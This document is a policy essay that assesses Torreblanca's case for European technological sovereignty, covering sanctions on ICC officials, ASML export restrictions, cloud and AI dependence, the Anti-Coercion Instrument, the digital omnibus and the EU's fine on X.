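In February 2025 the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court issued an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister. That May, the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft e-mail account and moved to a Swiss provider. Torreblanca says the United States forced Microsoft to withdraw the service.

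Microsoft describes it differently. Its president, Brad Smith, said that the company had never ceased or suspended its services to the court, and Microsoft said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection. Both versions can be true, since the official lost his account while the court kept its contract. But Microsoft's version, unlike the word "forced", suggests some negotiation. Microsoft also told the New York Times, whose article Torreblanca cites, that it had not suspended the accounts of four judges whom Washington sanctioned in June.

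This weakens Torreblanca's rule that American companies must comply first and litigate later, because Microsoft evidently had some room to act. The danger remains, however, because sanctions law forbids American companies to provide services to a listed person, and a company that misjudges an exception faces heavy penalties. The effects also go beyond e-mail. Mexico Business News' *The European Union Moves to Reduce US Technology Dependence* cites an Irish Times report that Kimberly Prost, a sanctioned judge at the court, suffered in her daily life because she relied on services under American control. This case is the best of Torreblanca's three because it involves a government, a legal order and a victim based in Europe. But the target was an international court, and Washington was not trying to change an EU law.

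### Which machines ASML may sell

ASML's machines print circuits onto silicon with light. The most advanced use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and an older generation uses deep ultraviolet light (DUV), which can still make quite advanced chips. Torreblanca writes that the Dutch government required ASML to "cease exporting" EUV machines. But ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China. The restrictions came in stages:

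- In 2019, after American lobbying, the Dutch government let ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to China lapse.
- From September 2023, it required licences for the more advanced DUV machines, and by January 2024 it had partly revoked a licence that covered two of those models.
- In September 2024, it extended its own licensing to two older DUV models that Washington had already restricted.

The January 2024 Wall Street Journal article that Torreblanca cites is about DUV machines. In the 2024 brief, he and Verdi wrote that ASML "stopped exporting semiconductors to China", which is wrong because ASML makes machines, not chips, and it kept selling older machines to China. The country accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024.

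The corrected history still supports Torreblanca's argument. The Dutch repeatedly restricted a profitable export under American pressure, and Washington had leverage partly because ASML's machines contain American components. It is less clear that the Dutch acted against their own interests. Torreblanca and Verdi allow that slowing China's progress may suit Europe, and mainly argue that Europe should be able to decide for itself.

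### How the United States became the greater worry

Franke and Torreblanca warned in 2021 that Europeans could become "digital colonies" if they depended on foreign providers, "particularly non-democratic states". In 2022, Ringhof and Torreblanca named China and Russia as the powers to counter, and wanted the EU to strengthen its alliance with the United States above all others. By January 2025, however, Torreblanca was warning that the United States might turn Europe into a digital colony, and he called its threats blackmail. In 2026 he concluded that Europe is more vulnerable to the Americans than to the Chinese.

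Torreblanca already had much of the evidence in 2022. He and Ringhof cited Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance to show that a dominant market position brings a risk of espionage, and noted that American companies owned or leased more than half of the world's submarine cable bandwidth. His later position differs mainly in its judgement of American intentions.

Torreblanca is probably right about the possible damage. When Amazon's cloud service failed in October 2025, apps and services across Europe went offline, including systems the Commission uses, according to The Parliament Magazine's *How the EU became a digital colony*. That was an accident at one company, and a deliberate withdrawal by all three large providers would be far worse than a shortage of gallium, which manufacturers can stockpile.

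But vulnerability also depends on how likely a government is to act, which makes the two dependencies much closer than Torreblanca allows. China has restricted supplies that European factories need, and in the Nexperia case it did so to reverse a European decision. An American cloud cut-off on that scale is still hypothetical, and American companies would lose one of their best markets if it happened.

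### Should American companies face the same assessment?

Torreblanca wants the EU to assess American companies as it has assessed Chinese ones, since both must obey governments whose laws reach into Europe.

American law gives Washington the power to obtain data and to stop services. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can order a company to hand over data it controls, even if the data are stored in Frankfurt. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad, and EUISS (2025), the EU's institute for security studies, notes that the market dominance of American companies has long helped the agencies do so. Washington stops services usually through sanctions, as in Khan's case.

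The obvious reply is that an ally governed by the rule of law is not comparable to a one-party state. An American company can challenge an order before an independent judge, and Microsoft fought one over e-mails stored in Ireland up to the Supreme Court. Congress and the press can expose abuses. A Chinese company that refused a demand from China's intelligence services would have no such protection. The EU's General Court also accepted American safeguards in September 2025, when it upheld the agreement that lets companies send personal data to the United States, though it judged American law as it stood in 2023.

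Torreblanca answers that the order takes effect before the court rules. This is a strong answer for services, because a hospital that loses its patient records for three weeks gains little from a favourable judgment the following year. It is weaker for espionage, where independent courts and public scrutiny make a real difference, even if American law protects Americans much better than Europeans.

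The argument calls for assessing suppliers equally, which need not mean treating them equally. An honest assessor could find Huawei too risky for a phone network, and Microsoft acceptable for a museum but not for a court. The business school IMD has published a similar argument for judging suppliers by evidence rather than nationality, and warns that replacing one foreign supplier with another may only change which country Europe depends on. EU policy seems to be going further. A draft law that Euronews (2026) described in June would effectively bar all non-European companies from the most sensitive public contracts.

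### AI models that nobody can switch off

At the end of 2026, the strongest public AI models are American, and the best models that anyone can download are Chinese and some months behind. Europe is a distant third. Torreblanca and Verdi reported in 2024 that American AI firms had received $335 billion in investment, while Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany had each struggled to raise $500 million. Mistral has since raised much more, with ASML as its main new investor, but it has not caught up.

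A hospital that uses a leading American model normally sends each request to servers that the company controls. Von Thun argues in *What Europe 2031 gets wrong* that Washington could order the company to stop answering, just as it could with cloud services. With a Chinese open-weight model, the hospital downloads the weights, the numbers produced by training, and runs the model on its own computers, so Beijing cannot withdraw it. By Torreblanca's test, a downloaded Chinese model leaves Europe less exposed than an American model run on the company's servers, which is hard to reconcile with ranking suppliers by how democratic their governments are.

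Downloading a model does not remove every risk. The model may have political censorship trained into it, or hidden behaviour that its users never discover. Beijing could also tell its companies to stop publishing weights. Europeans would keep the models they had, but these would soon fall behind. That might not matter for summarising patient notes, but it would matter a great deal for defending the hospital's network against attackers with newer models.

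The weights also need chips to run on. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that would have capped sales of advanced AI chips to most countries, including 17 of the 27 EU members. The Trump administration withdrew it before companies had to comply, but it showed that Washington could divide the EU by giving its members different access to chips. A ban on new chips would hurt Europe gradually, since chips already in European data centres would keep working.

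Dependence on cloud computing is the more urgent risk. A ministry that runs a Chinese model on Amazon's servers can lose access to it as quickly as it could to an American model. If the ministry owns the chips and keeps them on its own premises, neither the American nor the Chinese government can shut down the model it already has, though either could make it harder to get a better one.

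## What Torreblanca wants the EU to build and how it should resist coercion

Torreblanca expects Europe to depend on foreign technology for years, even if it starts building its own now. In *Defending EU Democracy and Sovereignty from the New Geopolitics of Technology*, he therefore proposes that the EU simultaneously build its own technology, protect itself against coercion in the meantime, defend democratic debate from interference through online platforms, and cooperate with other countries under similar pressure. His list of technologies, which runs from chips, cloud computing and AI to space and genomics, comes from the instructions that Commission president Ursula von der Leyen gave her new commissioner for technological sovereignty in 2024. He calls the effort "extremely costly" but does not rank the technologies or estimate their cost.

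### Money, factories and ordinary firms

Torreblanca and Verdi made more specific proposals in their 2024 brief for ECFR, and most of them concern money. By their figures, pension and insurance funds in the EU hold €13 trillion, while some €300 billion of European savings goes to the United States each year. They want the EU to complete its capital markets union, so that legal restrictions no longer stop these funds from investing in young technology companies, and a company selling shares for the first time can easily reach investors across Europe. If the funds moved 1 per cent of their assets into European technology, they would provide €130 billion. AI and cloud companies would probably gain most, because they have to pay for data centres long before they have enough customers. But the funds might still prefer American companies. Torreblanca points out in the 4liberty.eu interview that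 European pension funds already invest in them.

To support production, he and Verdi proposed a Critical Technology Industry Act, which they wanted the Commission to introduce within its first 100 days. It would attract investment in chips, AI, robotics and quantum technologies, including the components and machinery needed to make them, and could give priority to goods the EU mostly imports. The proposal suits chips well, but their examples do not include cloud computing, the dependence a foreign government could exploit fastest. Companies that work with data would benefit mainly from a separate proposal to apply the same digital rules in the same way across the EU.

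They also asked for larger public funds, through joint borrowing if necessary, and for research money that could support both civilian and military uses. An earlier EU scheme for strategic technologies set a discouraging precedent when it shrank from €10 billion to €1.5 billion. The United States, by comparison, committed $52.7 billion to semiconductors alone in 2022.

Torreblanca and Verdi's cheapest and perhaps most useful proposal is to create more centres like Germany's Fraunhofer institutes and France's Carnot institutes, which do applied research and training to help firms use new technology. They warned that on current trends only 20 per cent of European businesses would use AI by 2030, against an EU target of 75 per cent. That forecast was too gloomy, since Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20 per cent of firms with at least ten employees already used AI in 2025. The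 institutes could still affect what kind of AI firms use. An institute that taught a machine-tool maker to run an open model on its own computers would spread AI without making Europe easier to coerce, while one that recommended an American cloud service would spread AI but make Europe easier to coerce. Torreblanca and Verdi do not say which option the institutes should prefer.

The 100 days passed without a Critical Technology Industry Act. The Commission's budget proposal of July 2025 came closer to what they wanted, with a new competitiveness fund and €175 billion for the research programme Horizon Europe, nearly twice its current budget. In June 2026 the Commission published a plan for European technological sovereignty. The draft law reported that month would keep non-European companies out of the most sensitive public contracts. It goes beyond the 2024 brief because it would guarantee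 European producers customers as well as helping them to invest.

### Which technologies are worth the money?

The political economists Bob Hancké and Angela Garcia Calvo advise the EU to invest in future fields rather than areas it has already lost. This is sensible as industrial policy, because a European company that tried to copy Amazon's cloud would have to spend for years to catch up to where Amazon is now, and Amazon would have advanced further by then.

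The advice fits badly with Torreblanca's coercion test, however, because Europe is most vulnerable in the fields it has lost and not yet vulnerable in most of those where it still has a good chance of leading. Washington could do a great deal of damage by withholding cloud services, but nobody can coerce Europe by withholding a quantum computer that no hospital uses yet.

The EU should probably treat spending on security and spending on growth separately. Cloud capacity under European control would be a form of insurance. It would only need to keep hospitals, tax offices and armies running if access to American providers were cut off, not match Amazon's range or prices. That is far cheaper than replacing American providers across the whole market. The EU could then spend the money meant for growth as Hancké and Garcia Calvo recommend. Torreblanca proposes something close to this when he limits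 the European stack to areas where dependence creates economic or security risks, but his list of technologies is too long to work as a limit.

Bruegel would also prioritise research and development in critical technologies, target state aid more narrowly, and avoid "buy Europe" policies that conflict with the EU's international commitments. It would therefore presumably dislike the draft procurement law.

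### A cost above zero

Torreblanca wants the EU to rely on deterrence until it has alternatives. In the interview, he says Denmark's resistance to Trump's demand for Greenland shows that a weaker country can deter a stronger one without being able to win, as long as it can impose "a cost that is above zero".

Suppose, for example, that Washington threatens a tariff on European cars unless the EU weakens its platform rules, and that weaker rules would be worth €10 billion to American companies. If the EU refuses, it will answer the tariff by excluding American cloud providers from new public contracts, which would cost them €2 billion. If Washington sees a one-in-four chance that the EU will give way, it can expect to gain €2.5 billion and lose €1.5 billion, so the threat is worth making. If it sees only a one-in-ten chance, it can expect to gain €1 billion and lose €1.8 billion, so it does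 better not to make the threat. Even a small cost to American companies can therefore deter Washington, but only if the EU already has a reputation for refusing.

Torreblanca suggests several ways to impose such a cost:

- The EU could restrict or tax American digital services.
- It could use competition law to reduce the platforms' market power, and with it their political power. This takes years, so it is a poor answer to a threat with a deadline.
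- It could adopt common taxes, which would also pay for investment. EU tax laws need the agreement of all 27 governments, so Ireland or any other country could block them.
- It could use ASML's chip-making machines as a bargaining chip. But withholding them from American chipmakers would also hurt Europeans who buy the chips, and the machines contain American parts that Washington could withhold in turn.

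The EU's main legal tool is the Anti-Coercion Instrument, a 2023 regulation that lets it restrict trade, services, investment and access to public contracts. A Trier University blog traces it partly to Trump's first term, when he threatened France with tariffs over a tax on digital companies. The Commission first examines whether a foreign government is using economic pressure to force a decision on the EU or a member state. A qualified majority of member states must then agree that this is coercion, and the EU must try to negotiate before it retaliates. The regulation allows about four months for the examination and another eight to ten weeks for the member states' decision.

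The Greenland dispute of January 2026 was the best test so far of the EU's anti-coercion instrument. Trump threatened eight European countries, six of them EU members, with a 10 per cent tariff from 1 February and 25 per cent from 1 June, according to Bruegel's *The end of the Turnberry truce* (2026). The EU could not have completed the instrument's procedure before the first tariff took effect, so it could only threaten to start it. Trump dropped the tariffs within days. GPPi, a think-tank in Berlin, concludes that he responds to pressure, and EPC's *Brussels Economic Security Review* also credits Washington's growing belief that the EU might use the instrument. But European soldiers had also gone to Greenland, share prices had fallen and NATO's secretary general was negotiating with Trump, so it is hard to tell how much the instrument contributed.

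A faster procedure would make the EU's next threat of countermeasures more believable. At present, hesitant governments can stop the process before anyone has discussed a countermeasure. In GTPO's *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion* (2026), Lukas Schaupp proposes that the Commission alone should decide whether coercion is occurring, while governments keep control of the response.

### If Washington escalates

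In the worked example, Washington accepts its €2 billion loss. It could instead answer the cloud restrictions by limiting the services that European companies already use, a risk the Atlantic Council also raises. If the EU retaliated again, Washington could hint at withdrawing troops from Europe or ending intelligence sharing with Ukraine, and the EU could not make a comparable threat.

Torreblanca's colleague Tobias Gehrke discusses this problem in ECFR's *Brussels hold'em* (2025). A country has "escalation dominance" when it is stronger at so many levels that its opponent would probably lose by retaliating. Trump evidently believes the United States has it, and said of European retaliation, "They can try. But they can't." Gehrke thinks this is too simple, because Europeans have useful leverage in trade, technology, infrastructure and finance. He wants the EU to work out in advance how much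 using each form of leverage would harm both sides.

European leaders have nevertheless been cautious. After the EU accepted a trade deal at Turnberry in Scotland in 2025, António Costa, who chairs the meetings of EU leaders, said that escalating with an ally while the eastern border was under threat would have been "an imprudent risk". His caution is understandable because the Trump administration ties Europe's military dependence to disputes over trade and technology, as CSIS's *The Transatlantic Tech Clash* describes.

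A European cloud will not be enough if Washington can always turn a dispute about platforms into one about troops. Torreblanca has no good answer to this, because none of his four lines of action concerns defence. *Coercive Extractivism* (2026), a report from the Dutch institute Clingendael, is more complete. It too rejects flattery and calls for red lines and deterrence, but it also recommends that Europeans strengthen their defence industry and depend less on American energy.

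American technology companies may restrain Washington somewhat, since they want to keep their European customers. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to store backup data in Switzerland and to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. These promises support Torreblanca's claim that the companies lose business from coercion even before the EU retaliates.

### The digital omnibus

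In ECFR's *Thrown under the omnibus*, Torreblanca argues that if deterrence depends on a reputation for refusing, every concession weakens it. His example is the package that the Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify EU rules on data, privacy, cybersecurity and AI. EU representatives presented it to the Americans on 24 November. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, dismissed it and tied relief from the steel and aluminium tariffs to weaker platform rules. Teresa Ribera, a vice-president of the Commission, called this blackmail. Torreblanca concludes that the Trump administration treats a partial concession as an invitation to press for more.

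The omnibus did not satisfy Washington, but the episode does not show that it made the pressure worse. Trump had been attacking the platform rules since February, and the omnibus did not include the changes Lutnick wanted. The package was probably not mainly a concession to Americans either. Von der Leyen had promised to cut administrative burdens by at least 25 per cent, and by 35 per cent for smaller firms, after the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi partly blamed red tape for Europe's poor competitiveness. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Mistral and Airbus, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act.

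Torreblanca accepts that European firms lose time and money to overlapping obligations. In 2024 he and Verdi complained of a regulatory "jumble" and wanted the EU to look for duplicated rules and let firms test products under supervision before complying in full. He objects to the omnibus because it reduces privacy and AI safety protections as well as simplifying rules, and he thinks the EU should enforce its rules before deciding which ones to drop. Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, has been slow to enforce the privacy law, and he thinks politics has weakened the Commission's enforcement against American platforms.

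Critics blame regulation for Europe's dependence. Mike Masnick, in *The EU Wants To Grow Homegrown Tech* (2026), quotes an *Economist* article arguing that Europeans imported from America what their rules had stopped them from building. Masnick agrees that Europe is mostly to blame. Torreblanca replies that fragmented markets and a lack of capital matter more, and that strict rules made European cars, aircraft and medicines better. Cars are a weak example now that Chinese makers lead in electric ones. His point about capital is stronger, because a start-up that cannot raise money at home will leave even if the rules are simple.

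The AI part of the omnibus became law in July 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. It also banned AI apps that undress people in photographs. Torreblanca's complaint that the package mainly serves American companies is weaker here than for privacy, because a delay helps a small European developer as much as it helps Google. US pressure has continued, as he predicted. In September the US government announced it would join Elon Musk's case against an EU fine on X, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

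### Opening up X

The Commission had imposed that €120 million fine in December 2025, in its first decision of this kind under the Digital Services Act. Geese's *Europe Fined X, But It's Still Avoiding the Real Threat to Democracy* (2025) lists the violations: a deceptive verification mark, poor advertising transparency and obstruction of researchers seeking data. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's compliance plan, and X received six months to improve its advertising transparency and give researchers more access, according to TeleSíntese's *X, de Elon Musk, se curva à Lei de Serviços Digitais europeia* (2026).

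X is changing its conduct even while Washington supports its appeal, which is good evidence for Torreblanca's view that enforcement is one of the EU's few real powers. The act also doesn't single out American companies. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, counts nearly half of the companies under the act's strictest rules as non-American. In August the Commission added ChatGPT to the services those rules cover.

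Torreblanca worries more about Musk's own political messages, which none of the violations concerned. In *Musk's War on European Democracy*, an ECFR alert from June 2026, he describes how Musk called the British prime minister a criminal, backed a far-right party and spread fabricated statistics about rapes by migrants. The EU can do little about such messages directly. Castro and del Castillo made the same point about Musk's support for the far-right party Alternative for Germany, because freedom of expression protects such support. Britain has also left the EU, so the Digital Services Act does not apply there.

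Torreblanca instead wants to open X up by making social networks interoperable. His comparison with portable phone numbers omits the requirement that phone companies connect calls to each other's customers, which makes keeping a number useful. Someone who left X with their profile but could no longer reach anyone there would lose most of their audience, so most people would stay.

Connecting the networks would solve this, but it would not necessarily reduce Musk's influence, because his followers could stay on X and people on other networks could receive his posts too. A different kind of interoperability would help more by letting X's users replace its recommendation system with another company's. Musk could still post what he liked, but he would no longer decide how often X showed his posts to people who had not asked for them.

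The European Conservative's *From Regulation to Domination* objects that such rules could bring Brussels-approved standards into people's feeds. The objection would be serious if officials chose the recommendation systems, but it is weak if users choose them and can keep X's own.

EU law already requires the largest messaging services to work with other messaging services, but it has no such requirement for social networks (Bruegel, *It's time for the European Union to rethink personal social networking*, 2024). The Commission considered extending the rule to social networks in its 2026 review, but decided in July not to. Gullo (2026) criticised that decision in *European Commission Chooses to Keep EU Users Locked Up*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group.

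Governments could take a smaller step without a new law. In Supramundane Agency's *Europe's Vulnerable Public Sphere* (2026), Robin Berjon describes a proposal, made with Xan López of Instituto Meridiano, for public bodies to publish first on the AT Protocol, an open system that several networks can share. They would post under an identity they own, then copy their posts to X and the other platforms. If Musk closed a minister's account on X, the minister would still have a public channel that Musk does not control.

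### Tech Clubs and Latin America

The fourth line of action, partnerships, is the least developed. In the 2024 brief, Torreblanca and Verdi proposed "Tech Clubs" with countries that want to depend less on China or the United States. Members would coordinate export controls, promise each other access to materials and components, and share intelligence about threats to supply. They would not all have to be democracies, as long as their interests were close enough to Europe's.

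Torreblanca also points to the digital alliance between the EU and Latin America and the Caribbean as a model. He and Verdi cite a study by Fundación Carolina, a Spanish foundation, which found that coordinated European investment in the region's technology could, in the best case, raise the EU's economic impact there from €45 billion to €180 billion. They criticise Global Gateway, the EU's foreign investment programme, for funding mostly basic connections, which lets China supply the more advanced services that run on them. Better projects would win the EU friends and customers, and perhaps support for its rules. But they would not give the EU an alternative to American cloud providers, because Latin America depends on the same companies.

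Promises of access would do more to counter coercion. If South Korea promised to keep selling memory chips to Europe during a dispute with Washington, an American threat to cut off supplies would be less effective. But South Korea relies on American troops for its defence, so its government might find such a promise very hard to keep.
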